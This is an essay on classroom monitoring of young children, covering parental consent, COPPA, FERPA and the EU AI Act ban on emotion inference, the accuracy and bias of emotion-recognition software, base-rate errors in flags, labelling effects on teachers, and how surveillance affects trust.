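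The form doesn't settle whether the study was opt-in. It began by asking for permission and later told parents that they "may decline or withdraw", but the published text didn't explain what would happen if a parent did nothing. Rey may well be right that the study was opt-in, but in that case the form explained it badly, and the parent's reading was still reasonable. The parent also said she learned only by questioning staff that the researchers would put stickers on children who opted out. That is hard to reconcile with leaving out the whole class, though somebody at the school may have misunderstood the plan.

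Holtz said that the outreach was meant to find out how families would feel about such a project, and that researchers often end studies early after this kind of feedback. A permission form is an odd way to ask how people feel, because a parent who returns it has agreed to something. But the university did listen to the feedback and ended the study everywhere while it was still looking for sites, which no single family could have achieved by declining.

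### Twenty families and one room

Permission from 19 families would not have been enough to record with the Washington cameras. A parent can consent to a recording only on behalf of their own child, and a video of a boy building a tower also shows the girl handing him the bricks.

This problem is much smaller at home. Li and colleagues recommend telling parents who record their young children at home that they can pause the recorder at any time, or have some or all of the audio destroyed. A parent can't pause a recorder at school because she isn't there. If she has the recording of a class of 20 destroyed, she also destroys the record of 19 other children, whose parents may have wanted to keep it.

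A school that needs every family's agreement will often fail to get it, even when nearly everybody is in favour. If each of 20 families independently agrees with probability p, the chance that all of them agree is p^20, the same calculation used earlier for the badges.

| Chance that each family agrees | Chance that all 20 agree | Average number of classes to ask before one agrees |
|---|---|---|
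| 99% | 82% | 1.2 |
| 95% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 90% | 12% | 8.2 |

A researcher needs each family to be almost 97 percent likely to agree just to have an even chance with a class.

Unreturned forms matter even more for recording a class than they do for badges. Suppose a class has 20 families, each with a 95 percent chance of being in favour, and one in ten never replies, whatever its view. If every family has to say yes, the chance of recording the class is 0.855^20, or about 4 percent. If silence counts as yes, only a family that returns an objection can stop the recording, and the chance rises to 0.955^20, or about 40 percent. Researchers therefore have a strong incentive to treat silence as agreement, and might leave the form a little vague about what silence means.

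If a school lacks the authority to record a class without parents' permission, 19 families who agree can't give permission for a twentieth who hasn't. The head teacher might object that this gives one family a veto, and that schools don't need unanimity to choose the school play. But the school already has the authority to choose the play, and consults parents out of courtesy or good sense. If it had the same authority to record the class, it wouldn't need a unanimous vote for that either. A majority in favour does show that the project is popular, which is worth knowing.

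A unanimity rule also puts pressure on the last family to answer. Once 19 of 20 families have agreed, the last one knows that refusing will disappoint the others, and the teacher very likely knows it too. The school can reduce this pressure by collecting the answers in sealed envelopes and announcing only whether the class will take part.

### The child who is left out

Excluding the whole class, as the university said it would, is the cleanest solution. The child whose parents refused stays with her friends and her teacher, and no camera records her. But excluding the class disadvantages the researchers and any classmates who would have benefited, as well as the child herself if people find out which family refused.

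Masking blurs one child in the footage so that the rest of the class can stay in the study. The camera still films her, and a person or software has to find her in every frame to blur her. Landymore, in *Parents Explode in Fury at School's Plan to Constantly Film Their Children*, asks how this would realistically work. Children are hard to track because they turn round, swap jumpers and crawl under tables, and blurring a girl's face doesn't disguise her voice. Masking limits what later viewers can see, which is useful for a conference clip, but it doesn't address a family's objection to the filming itself.

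A sticker makes masking easier because whoever edits the video can see which child to remove. The other children can see it too, and a four-year-old who asks why she has a sticker will get an answer about a decision her parents made. If the researchers must use stickers, they should give one to every child, with a difference that only the researchers would notice.

A child whose parents refuse permission can be kept off the video by moving her to a separate room, but in the Washington study this might have separated her from her classmates and usual teacher for two and a half hours on each of four mornings. Children are entitled to their ordinary morning at preschool, so a school that took it away because parents refused would be coercing those parents. Keeping the child in the room but out of shot is not much better when the teacher wears the camera, because the teacher would have to avoid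 her.

It would be fairer to move the recording than to move a child whose parents haven't agreed to it. The researchers could film a short activity in another room with a small group of children whose parents had agreed, while everyone else carried on as usual. The data would be less natural, and this approach wouldn't suit a study of ordinary classroom life, but only children with permission would have to leave the room.

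### When American schools can agree for parents

In the United States, a school can sometimes consent to data collection in the parents' place. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) generally requires websites and online services to get a parent's consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13. Guidance from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law, has long let schools give that consent for classroom software. K-12 Dive reports that they still can, as long as the company uses the data only for educational, not commercial, purposes.

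In 2024 the FTC proposed writing this exception into its regulations, but the final version, the FTC's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), left it out. The FTC explained that the Department of Education was planning changes to the main student privacy law and that the two sets of rules might conflict. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC finalizes COPPA rule*, the FTC also dropped proposed limits on how education companies could use student data commercially. Schools therefore rely on guidance, which an agency can change more easily than a regulation.

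Most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply with the amended COPPA rule, according to Davis Polk's *FTC prioritizes COPPA enforcement*. Mondaq's *COPPA's amended rule is now in full effect* explains that the rule now treats voiceprints, faceprints and facial templates as personal information. So a school could probably agree to an app that uses children's voices to help them read, but not to the company using the same voices to develop a product for other customers. It is less clear how the law applies to a ceiling camera, because Congress had websites in mind, and a child who walks under a camera isn't going online.

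The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the US student privacy law, covers identifiable information from a pupil's education record at institutions that enrol students and receive money from the Department of Education (ACLU, 2025). It therefore doesn't apply to a private preschool without such funding. Schools must get a parent's consent before they disclose this information, but there are 16 exceptions, according to Venzke's written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives. One exception lets a school treat a contractor as a "school official" if the contractor does work that staff would otherwise do and the school directly controls how it uses the records. A school could use this exception to send classroom video to an analytics company without asking any parent. FERPA also gives parents little help if they object to the recording itself, because the law mainly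 concerns disclosure.

FERPA does give parents some power over the results. An isolation score that the school stores under a child's name and shares among staff is probably an education record, so her parents could inspect it and ask for a correction. The U.S. Department of Education has reminded schools to tell families about these rights. The Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions* explains that a teacher's private notes don't count as education records if she keeps them as a memory aid and shows them only to a substitute. Parents can't sue under FERPA if a school ignores it, though. The department investigates violations and can ultimately withhold federal money (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

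The FERPA changes that the FTC was waiting for were still only planned in the summer of 2026. Nixon Peabody's *Department of Education sets 2026 higher ed rule agenda* (2026) lists negotiations over new FERPA rules for September, and an agency normally holds such negotiations before it proposes a rule.

American law often allows a school to decide without the parents, but that doesn't show that it should. The limit to educational purposes makes moral sense because it roughly matches the limit on a school's own authority. The exception for contractors depends on who controls the data, not on how much the data reveals, so it can apply in much the same way to a list of lunch orders and a year of classroom video.

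### Parents who want to see more

Plenty of parents would like more monitoring. A father whose three-year-old cried at drop-off may want a live classroom feed to check on him from work. His wish is understandable, especially if his son can't yet tell him what happened during the day. Citron and Waldman cite a Microsoft survey in which 90 percent of parents said they tried to monitor the digital activities of their 6-to-12-year-olds, so if a school offered a feed, some parents would probably use it.

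A parent's permission covers only their own child, but a classroom video feed shows the whole class. If two adults from each of 20 families can log in, 40 people can watch any one child, and 38 of them are not her parents. They can see her wet herself or hit somebody, and can take screenshots. If one of the families is hiding from a former partner, the feed could reveal where to find them.

The feed could help the boy a great deal if it revealed that an adult was treating him badly. On an ordinary day it mostly relieves his father's anxiety, and the boy has to learn to manage without his father while his father watches. Citron and Waldman argue that children need some privacy from their parents to mature, and that companies benefit most from laws that leave children's privacy to parental control. Their argument is about online life and mostly older children. A three-year-old needs much less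 privacy from his father than a teenager does, but a company that sells live feeds profits from worried parents in both cases.

On Blustein's view, parents have a claim to information because they need it to look after their child. That gives the father a strong claim to know whether his son settled down, and a much weaker one to watch him all morning. The teacher could text him at ten o'clock that the boy has stopped crying and is playing with the trains. He would then know what he needs to know without seeing anybody else's child.

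## Stigmatising inferences

A text saying that a boy is playing with the trains tells his father what the teacher saw. If an app told him instead that his son was "withdrawn", that would be a conclusion drawn by software, and he might well believe it. The teacher who takes over the class in September might believe it too. Parents can agree to badges without knowing what conclusions the software will draw about their children.

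In his 1963 book *Stigma*, the sociologist Erving Goffman described a stigma as an attribute that deeply discredits the person who has it. Whether an attribute is discrediting depends on other people. Teachers once forced left-handed children to write with their right hands, for example, but hardly anyone now objects to left-handedness. Bruce Link and Jo Phelan argued in 2001 that stigma also requires power, because a label does damage when the people who apply it can lower someone's status or exclude them. One five-year-old calling another a baby usually has little consequence, but a school has this power because it writes reports and assigns children to groups.

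An inference is stigmatising if it attaches a discrediting label to a child and changes how others treat her. Inferring that a girl is isolated need not stigmatise her. If a teacher responds by seating her beside a friendly classmate, and nobody mentions the inference again, she has probably benefited. Even a true inference can stigmatise. Software could correctly infer that a boy is anxious, and he could still suffer if every adult at the school began treating him as fragile.

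### The child in the sandpit

Nasri and colleagues put sensor belts on pupils at two Dutch special-needs schools. They could see that one child was playing alone in the sandpit, but not why. If a school had used those belts to rate its pupils, it could have gone wrong in the measurement, the inference from the child's behaviour to her state of mind, the label, or the treatment that followed.

The belt data might have been wrong about whether she was alone. The GPS loggers were accurate to between 1 and 10 metres, so they could record a child in the sandpit as being at the swings. The proximity tags registered only face-to-face contact, so they might have missed two children digging side by side with their heads down. The researchers checked their results against video, but a busy school probably would not.

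Even a perfect measurement would not show how a child felt. Nasri and colleagues give three possible reasons why an autistic child in their study kept apart: preference, difficulty in joining the other children, or exclusion by them. A child who likes being alone needs nothing from the teacher, but one who doesn't know how to join a game needs some help, and if the others are shutting her out, the teacher should talk to them. Latecomers to a game can also be left out because the play area is too small. The researchers suggest that future systems should let children report their own feelings, in interviews or on a smartwatch. This is a good idea, and a teacher can do much of this without the belts.

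Labelling a child "isolated" because they spent most of one morning's break alone in the sandpit turns an observation about that morning into a description of the child. The label omits any uncertainty about the measurement and the possible explanations for the behaviour. It may also depend on an arbitrary threshold, as in the example class.

If the teacher then sends a different classmate to join the child in the sandpit every day, the others will soon work out that adults think something is the matter with that child. This can happen even if the rating is correct.

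Nasri and colleagues recommend that future studies use a positioning method accurate to about 10 centimetres. This would largely solve the measurement problem but would not address the other three.

### What software sees in a child's face

Software that reads faces is supposed to fill this gap by detecting feelings directly. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues published a review of whether facial movements reveal emotions. They found that adults scowl when angry roughly 30 percent of the time, which is more often than chance would predict but too seldom for a scowl detector to find most angry people. People also scowl when they are concentrating, as young children do over a jigsaw. The review predates today's software, but better cameras can't fix this problem because it comes from how seldom angry people scowl.

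The highest accuracy figures tend to come from standard sets of pictures. *Overconfident, but angry at least*, a study of adults, cites a test in which the commercial program FaceReader correctly named 88 percent of the expressions in two such sets, slightly more than human judges did. But *More than just smiling* compared FaceReader with trained human coders on the small muscle movements that make up an expression, and found acceptable agreement on only 10 of 25 movements.

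Some movements are easy to detect, though. *Identification of smile events using automated facial expression recognition*, a pilot study, tested software on 79 selected clips from autism assessments. The software found 27 of the 28 smiles and reported two that weren't there. The researchers warn that smiles are harder to detect in ordinary settings, because restless children move about and cover their faces with their hands or hair. Detecting a smile doesn't establish why a child is smiling, since children also smile when they are nervous or have just misbehaved.

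*Whose Face Is It Anyway?* (Hallmen, Kampa and André, 2026) tested five freely available models on several collections of children's faces. All five had learned to recognise emotions mainly from pictures of adults. On studio portraits of children posing an expression, four of the five were right 89 to 96 percent of the time. On 1,192 more varied photographs of children aged two to eight, the five were right 49 to 64 percent of the time. They did worst on video of children reacting spontaneously. In one such collection, they were right 30 to 42 percent of the time, while always answering "happy" would have been right about 34 percent of the time.

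The models tended to make the same mistakes. On average, they labelled frightened faces as surprised more often (56 percent) than as frightened (38 percent). They correctly labelled 69 percent of faces with closed mouths but only 46 percent of those with open mouths, apparently because they associate a dropped jaw with surprise. Part of that gap reflects which expressions the children posed with their mouths open, but 10 to 21 points remained after the researchers adjusted for this. Looking away from the camera also lowered accuracy a little. These conditions are not rare in a classroom, where children talk, look around and breathe through their mouths when they have colds.

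The problem is not specific to children, since the same models scored only 44 to 68 percent on a standard set of everyday photographs dominated by adults. Much of it also looks fixable. When Hallmen and colleagues retrained only the last stage of each model on some children's faces, accuracy rose by 13 to 28 points on the two largest collections. But the gain didn't carry over to other collections of children's faces, so a vendor that tuned its software in one school couldn't assume that it would work in another.

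Suitable pictures of very young children are also scarce. *Development and Validation of the Children's Emotions Database (CED)* (Koltcheva and Popivanov, 2025) presents one of the first collections to include preschoolers' more complex expressions, using pictures of three six-year-olds.

Better training data would help models recognise expressions. But their scores measure how well they match the expression a child posed or the one human raters saw, so a model with a perfect score could still be wrong about what the child was feeling.

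### Attention, posture and voice

Anyone who wants to test an attention detector has to decide what counts as the right answer, and researchers have chosen quite different things.

One way to define a student's engagement is by what an observer would say about it. *Zero-Shot Vision-Language Models for Classroom Engagement Recognition* (2026) tests general-purpose AI models that can interpret images. One of its prompts tells the model to score a student 0 for behaviour such as looking away from the screen or yawning, and 3 for behaviour such as leaning forward or showing curiosity. A model could follow this scale perfectly and still be wrong about a girl who is yawning because she slept badly, or a boy who is staring out of the window while he works out a sum.

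Another choice is to ask the pupils. *SetEasy* (2026), a study of high-school students, took their answers to a questionnaire as the truth and averaged separate scores for thinking, feeling and behaviour. Pupils know whether they were bored, but the average can be the same for someone who enjoyed a lesson without understanding it and someone who understood it but hated it. The questionnaire was meant for college students. The researchers had to simplify it for teenagers, and hardly any five-year-old could fill it in.

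*EduGage* (2026) asked people how hard it was to pay attention to educational videos, then checked whether they learned less from the videos where paying attention was harder. There were only eight videos, and the paper states that the check doesn't validate the measure for individuals, though a teacher would see a rating of an individual on her screen.

Emotions seem no easier to recognise in voices. In a 2009 competition, research teams tried to recognise emotions in recordings of German children aged 10 to 13 talking to a robot dog. The best entries scored only about 42 percent with five categories and about 70 percent with two. Modern speech models probably do better, but younger children speak less clearly, and a classroom is noisier than a room with one child and a robot.

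### Who gets the wrong label

Errors in an engagement score are likely to affect the same children repeatedly. Many autistic children avoid eye contact even when they are listening. A deaf child may be watching an interpreter instead of the teacher. A child with facial paralysis may be unable to make the expression the software is designed to detect. In an experiment published by Dustin Sarver and colleagues in 2015, boys aged 8 to 12 with ADHD tended to do better on memory tasks when they moved more, while boys without ADHD tended to do worse. Software that treated fidgeting as inattention could therefore give the boys with ADHD their lowest scores when they were working best.

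Sensors that pick up young children's bodily signals raise the same problem, because a racing heart could mean that a child is afraid or has just run in from the playground. Memari and Ruggles want particular scrutiny of contactless sensors of this kind, including safeguards against misinterpretation and stigma.

These concerns do not rule out software that helps disabled children. A clinician who counts smiles during an autism assessment is trying to answer a question already raised about that child, and she can consider the count alongside everything else she observes. A classroom system that rates everyone applies one idea of normal behaviour to children who may have good reasons for behaving differently.

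The evidence on racial bias in face software is mixed. Hallmen and colleagues found almost no difference in accuracy between Black children (60 percent) and White children (61 percent). Accuracy was 53 percent for South Asian children, but the sample included only ten of them, and the researchers call the result exploratory. They suspect that the models were trained on too few South Asian faces.

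Equal accuracy across racial groups is encouraging, but it doesn't guarantee equal treatment. A program could misread fear equally often in White and Black children, but mistake it for surprise in White children and for anger in Black children. A teacher is much more likely to punish a child for anger than for surprise. A school that asks a vendor about racial bias should therefore ask which mistakes the software makes for each group.

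### Why most flags can be wrong

A system can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the children it flags when the trait it looks for is rare. The share of a group that really has a trait is called the base rate.

Suppose that 5 percent of 1,000 children have a trait such as severe social anxiety. Suppose also that software flags 85 percent of the children who have the trait and 10 percent of those who don't.

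| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the trait | 42.5 | 7.5 | 50 |
| Doesn't have it | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 137.5 | 862.5 | 1,000 |

The software flags about 138 children, and the share of those flags that are right is

42.5 / 137.5 ≈ 0.31

or 31 percent. In an average class of 20, this means one child who has the trait and about two who don't have it but get a flag anyway.

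Published accuracy figures can hide this. Luján-Mora (2025) reports an emotion detector for Moodle, an online learning platform, with a precision of 87 percent and a recall of 85 percent. Precision is the share of a system's flags that are right, and recall is the share of real cases that it catches. Precision depends on the base rate, which is the share of children who have the trait, so it can vary from school to school. If half the examples in a test had the trait, a system with these scores would wrongly flag about 13 percent of the rest. With the same error rates in a school where only 5 percent of the children had the trait, about 26 percent of the system's flags would be right.

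Doctors often accept odds like these in screening, because they follow up with a better test before treating anybody. A flagged child has the trait 31 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for a child picked at random, so a teacher who takes a flag as a reason to watch a child quietly for a few days is using it sensibly. But she can't tell from a red dot beside a name that the flag is more than twice as likely to be wrong as right.

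An ambient system also keeps checking. Suppose it rates the children once a week for ten weeks, and that each week's errors are independent of the last. The chance that a child without the trait gets at least one wrong flag is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65 percent, which is about 619 of the 950 unaffected children. If a single flag goes on a child's record, most of the school will have one by the end of term.

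Real checks aren't independent, because many errors come from lasting features of the child or the room. A boy who usually has his mouth open will have it open next week too, and a girl whose seat is half hidden from the camera will probably still be sitting there. At the extreme, the software would wrongly flag the same 95 children every week and never flag the other 855. The actual pattern is presumably somewhere between that and full independence.

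If errors persist, fewer children are wrongly flagged, but the consequences are worse for those who are. If the results are independent, a school could remove nearly all the mistakes by acting only on children with at least five flags in ten weeks. About 52 children would reach five, and 50 of them would have the trait. If the results repeat exactly, this rule makes no difference, because the same 138 children reach five flags and only 31 percent of them have the trait. But the teacher has now seen the same results ten times and will probably be more confident in them.

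### What labels do to teachers and pupils

A wrong label matters most if it changes what happens to the child. *Pygmalion in the Classroom* (1968) is the famous evidence that it can. The psychologist Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson, the principal of a Californian elementary school, gave the school's pupils an IQ test and told teachers it could identify children who were about to bloom intellectually, but they had picked the "bloomers", about a fifth of the pupils, at random.

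Eight months later the bloomers had gained 12.2 IQ points on average, and the other children 8.4. The difference of 3.8 points is modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. The gap was about 15 points in first grade and nearly 10 in second, with no reliable effect among older children. That pattern would worry anyone planning to rate five-year-olds, but the first-grade result is based on only a handful of bloomers, and critics pointed out that the test had given some of the youngest children implausible scores.

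In 2005, Lee Jussim and Kent Harber reviewed the research that followed. They concluded that teachers' expectations do affect pupils' results, but usually not by much, with typical correlations of about 0.1 to 0.2. Squared, these correlations mean that expectations account for roughly 1 to 4 percent of the variation in results. The effects seemed more likely to fade over the years than to build up. They also argued that expectations predict results mostly because teachers are right about their pupils. However, they found signs of much larger effects on pupils from stigmatised groups, including Black pupils and those from poor families.

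So, contrary to popular belief, a label does not determine a child's future. A small average effect can still matter if it comes from a mistake and falls mainly on children who are already disadvantaged. The experiments also provide more evidence about flattering labels than about stigmatising ones, because researchers can tell teachers that randomly chosen children are gifted but cannot ethically tell them that randomly chosen children are disturbed.

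How well the teacher already knows the child seems to make a big difference. In 1984 Stephen Raudenbush combined the results of 18 experiments like Rosenthal and Jacobson's and found almost no effect on IQ when teachers had known their pupils for more than two weeks before hearing the false information. A teacher who has taught a girl since September will probably trust her own impressions over a red dot. Next year's teacher, who will read the girl's file before meeting her, may be more influenced by it.

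It therefore matters how long schools keep these ratings and where they send them. In England a pupil's educational record follows her to her next school, and standard guidance recommends that her last school keep it until she is 25. If an isolation rating became part of that record when she was five, it could stay on file for 20 years. If the school instead deletes the rating at the end of term, it can influence only adults who have had the chance to get to know her.

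### Teachers are biased too

Teachers already form opinions about children, and some of those opinions are unfair. A supporter of sensors can argue that sensors should be compared with these teachers, not with an ideal observer. Software at least applies the same rule to every child, and outsiders can test it on thousands of faces, which they can't do with a teacher's hunches.

The best-known evidence of such unfairness in preschools comes from a 2016 study by Walter Gilliam and colleagues at Yale. They asked about 130 early educators to watch video clips of four preschoolers, a Black boy, a Black girl, a White boy and a White girl, and look for challenging behaviour. The clips contained none. An eye tracker showed that the educators looked longer at the Black children, especially the boy. When asked which child had needed most of their attention, 42 percent named the Black boy, 34 percent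 the White boy, 13 percent the White girl and 10 percent the Black girl.

The study didn't follow educators back to their classrooms, so it can't establish whether they punish the children they watch most closely more often. In a second part, the participants read a description of a child's misbehaviour, with a name chosen to suggest the child's race and sex. White educators rated the behaviour as less severe when the name suggested a Black child, possibly because they expected worse from Black children to begin with. Bias therefore doesn't always lead educators to judge Black children's behaviour more harshly. But a teacher who watches one boy more than the others will catch him misbehaving more often, even if they all behave alike.

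Teachers also misread faces. Amy Halberstadt and colleagues found in 2020 that trainee teachers were more likely to see anger that wasn't there in Black children's faces than in White children's. Together with Hallmen and colleagues' finding that software was almost equally accurate for the two groups, this makes a reasonable case for software.

The case is weaker for judgements such as "engaged" or "disruptive", because developers usually train the software on human ratings. If the raters watched the Black boys more suspiciously, the model will learn their bias, and its scores will look more objective than their ratings. A flag could also have much the same effect as the instruction in the Yale study, where educators expected trouble because the researchers had told them to look for it. Seeing "at risk" next to a boy's name could lead a teacher to look for trouble from him.

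Sensors could do more to correct bias if schools used them to measure what adults do. The Yale researchers tracked educators' eyes to see where they were looking, and didn't need to infer anything about a child's mind. A school could similarly measure behaviour by counting how often a teacher speaks to each child or recording whom she calls on. A teacher who learned that she hardly ever talked to the quiet girls would know what to change. The Wildflower teachers wanted sensors of their own for a similar reason. Counting would still involve recording children, and employers could misuse the results against teachers, but nobody would be labelled anxious or isolated.

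### The European ban on inferring emotions

The European Union has banned much of this kind of inference in schools. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) of its AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* explains how the Commission interprets the ban, but it isn't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over the interpretation.

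The Act's preamble gives two kinds of reason for the ban. One is that emotion recognition has limited reliability, lacks specificity and doesn't generalise well, which closely matches the criticisms in Barrett's review. The other is the imbalance of power at work and in education. Kupiec argues in *Teaching without emotions* that power is the main reason, so the ban would stand even if the software became perfectly accurate. He seems to be right, because the Act generally allows shops to use the same technology on customers, subject to other rules, and poor accuracy alone would be no reason to treat shops and schools differently.

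The ban applies to pupils of any age. Kupiec includes nurseries, reasoning that the institution's authority over the learners is what matters. The Commission's wording covers nurseries slightly less clearly. It describes educational institutions as normally accredited and mentions certificates, which few nurseries issue, as a key feature. An unaccredited playgroup might therefore try to argue that it falls outside the ban.

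The exceptions to the ban are narrow. The European Commission accepts medical uses such as helping autistic students, but "therapeutic" systems must be certified medical devices. Neither general monitoring of wellbeing nor software meant to detect depression in a school qualifies. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, not theft or vandalism. Even then, the school must show that the system is necessary, limit its use, and look for less intrusive alternatives. Pain and tiredness count as physical states, not emotions, so the ban wouldn't cover a wristband that detects a child's seizures.

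Attention is less obviously an emotion. The Act's preamble lists happiness, anger and shame among its examples, but not attention. However, the Commission gives inferring students' "interest and attention" as an example of a prohibited use, and *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a system that monitors the attention of students or teachers. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat boredom and curiosity as emotions, while a system that detects a driver losing focus through drowsiness falls outside the definition. The engagement rating in the example class, which software computes from five-year-olds' faces and gaze, is therefore very probably illegal in the EU if a school uses it in ordinary teaching.

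A vendor might avoid the ban by leaving the inference to the teacher. The Commission allows a school to track students' eyes during an online exam, provided that the software doesn't infer emotions. By the same reasoning, an app could perhaps report that a girl looked at the board for 40 percent of the lesson and let her teacher conclude that she was bored. The girl could then end up with the same label as if the software had made the forbidden inference. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that it is also unclear whether the ban covers a system that infers emotions only as a secondary function, such as one that mainly monitors students during a test.

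The ban may not cover the isolation rating at all. It applies only to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about someone's body or behaviour, such as her face, voice or way of moving. A badge's coordinates may not count, although the Commission does include body movements. Unlike "lonely", "isolated" can also describe where a child spends her time without naming a feeling, so a vendor could change its legal position by swapping one word for the other on the dashboard, even though the two labels would be about as damaging to the child. The Act also exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and most sensing of young children so far has been of that kind.

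The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, left the wording of the ban on emotion recognition unchanged. It added prohibitions on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) reports in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. According to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, the amendment also postponed the detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include emotion recognition systems where they are still legal, to 2 December 2027. Until then, a school that relies on the medical or safety exception must still stay within the exception's limits and obey data protection law, but the system it buys doesn't have to meet the Act's high-risk requirements.

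## Trust between children, teachers and families

Even when a badge is legal and its ratings are correct, monitoring can change how a child and her teacher regard each other. Critics often say that monitoring "destroys trust", but this is hard to assess unless they specify who trusts whom. They could mean a child's trust in her teacher, the teacher's trust in the child, a family's trust in the school or a teacher's trust in her employer. Monitoring could damage one of these and leave the others unchanged, or even strengthen them.

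### Trusting, relying and checking

Much of the philosophical work on trust goes back to a 1986 article by Annette Baier. Rooney (2010) explains in *Trusting children* that Baier thought trusting someone means relying on their good will towards you, which leaves you open to harm if that good will ends.

People can rely on someone without trusting them. Baier's example was Immanuel Kant, whose neighbours could set their clocks by his daily walk. If he overslept they would be disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he never took the walk for their sake.

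Verified compliance means relying on people to behave well because others are checking. Baier imagined shoppers who no longer trust one another not to poison the food on the shelves but can still rely on everyone's fear of the security guards. A school relies on children in the same way when it counts on them to behave because a camera is running. This kind of reliance is sometimes enough. Parents want the nursery gate locked at night, and a locked gate doesn't depend on anyone's good will.

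Trust also gives the other person some discretion. A mother who leaves her son at preschool doesn't specify how the teacher should comfort him if he falls. Baier thought contracts were a poor model for trust, partly because so much trust is between unequal people. A baby trusts her parents enough to accept food long before she can agree to anything. Young children can therefore trust adults, and adults can betray them, even though children can't give valid consent.

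Baier also proposed a test for whether a trusting relationship is decent. Roughly, it should survive each side learning what the other relies on. A school fails this test if parents trust it only because they don't know about its microphones. Such a school can keep parents' trust for years without deserving it.

Checking on someone doesn't always signal distrust. A teacher who marks a spelling test isn't accusing anyone of cheating, and parents who trust a babysitter still phone to check in. A critic who argues that classroom sensors damage trust therefore has to explain how their effect differs from that of ordinary checking.

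### What a child tells her teacher

Suppose a five-year-old mentions to her teacher that her father slept in the car last night. The teacher might comfort her, talk privately with her mother, or report it if she thinks the girl is in danger. Schools require teachers to pass some things on, but the girl otherwise relies on her teacher to decide what to do with the remark. If the girl is wearing a recorder, the remark is also in an audio file, and the teacher no longer controls who hears it.

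Sensors can also make the teacher part of the monitoring system. In the example class, she fastens the vests, reads the ratings and acts on them. A nine-year-old who knew how the ratings worked might reasonably wonder whether his teacher sat beside him because she had noticed he was sad or because a dot had turned red. A four-year-old probably wouldn't wonder about this and would be glad of the company.

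There is some evidence that adults dislike being monitored, even when it brings them useful help. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education*, showed 132 Australian university students videos of imaginary systems, some of which detected attention from gaze or emotion from the face. Help came either as a hint on the screen or from a teacher. The students valued well-aimed help but disliked the monitoring, whichever method it used. They preferred hints to help from a teacher, partly because they wanted to control their own learning and partly because they feared embarrassment in front of their classmates.

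The participants were adults reacting to mock-ups, and they could manage with a hint on a screen. A five-year-old often needs help from a person, so if monitoring made her teacher's help embarrassing, she would have nothing to use instead.

However, monitoring could also increase a child's trust. If an isolation rating leads a teacher to notice a shy girl she had overlooked since September, and the teacher then gets to know her, the girl may well trust the teacher more. The rating would be needed only in the first few days, and the trust would come from what the teacher did afterwards.

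### When the teacher trusts the child

Rooney argues that accounts of trust pay too little attention to what children gain when adults trust them. She counts it as trust when a teacher needs the class hamster fed and relies on a boy to do it, and also when the teacher lets him take a note to the office alone for the first time, mostly for his sake, to show confidence in him. She cites the philosopher Bernd Lahno, who observes that a teacher may give a responsible job to a pupil she considers a risky choice, because being trusted may make him try harder.

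A location badge makes this harder. The teacher can still send the boy to the office, but if she can follow him on a screen, she leaves little up to him. He also loses the chance to do the errand properly when nobody would know if he stopped to play with the coats. Rooney concludes that surveillance may deny children important opportunities to trust and to earn trust. Her argument is philosophical, and she doesn't measure how often this happens or how much it matters.

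Very young children may have few such opportunities anyway, because adults watch three-year-olds nearly all the time, and for good reason. The loss is probably greater for a ten-year-old. But the argument still applies to some extent in a nursery, because an adult's attention has far more gaps than a ceiling camera's coverage. Those gaps give young children most of their privacy, such as when two four-year-olds share a secret behind the bookcase.

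In a 2007 essay, the philosopher of education Bryan Warnick compared cameras with the in-person watching that schools have always done, and considered how cameras might affect education as a moral enterprise that depends on trust. One difference is that a recording lets people return to a child's misbehaviour after it has been resolved. A teacher who sees a girl shove a classmate can wait for her to apologise and then let the matter drop. If the shove was recorded, someone who never saw the apology can bring up the shove months later.

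Monitoring can also make the person doing it more suspicious. In a 1958 experiment by Lloyd Strickland, adults supervised two workers who produced the same amount, but the set-up made them check on one much more often. Afterwards they trusted that worker less, apparently believing that he had worked only because they were checking. A teacher whose class behaves well under a camera all year might make the same mistake. She would have learned little about how the children behave without it, so she might be reluctant to switch it off.

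### Eighty preschoolers and a television camera

In 1975 the psychologists Mark Lepper and David Greene reported the most relevant experiment on young children. In it, 80 preschoolers aged four and five solved puzzles in individual sessions. The researchers told some of them that an adult would watch from time to time through a visible television camera. The camera pointed away from the others.

The experiment in *Effects of Surveillance on Intrinsic Motivation* (Rajala, 1976) also varied the amount of surveillance, with some of the monitored children watched for four of the six puzzles and others for only one. Some children also expected to win a turn with very attractive toys by doing the puzzles, while others did not know a reward was coming.

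Two weeks later, the researchers unobtrusively recorded how much the children played with the same activity in their ordinary classrooms. Children who had worked under the camera showed significantly less interest than those who hadn't, and so did children who had expected a reward.

Surveillance during one puzzle reduced children's interest about as much as surveillance during four. If that holds in classrooms, running cameras less often would do little to protect children's interest. But if the 80 children were split evenly, there were only about 27 at each level of surveillance, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between one puzzle and four.

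Lepper and Greene measured interest in an activity, not trust. A child can lose interest in puzzles and still trust the adult who provided them. The experiment is relevant to trust because its likely explanation is that children who do something under a camera conclude that they did it because an adult was checking. Lepper and Henderlong (2000), in *Turning "Play" into "Work" and "Work" into "Play"*, give a similar explanation for the effect of rewards. People who come to feel like "pawns" rather than the "origins" of what they do tend to lose interest in it.

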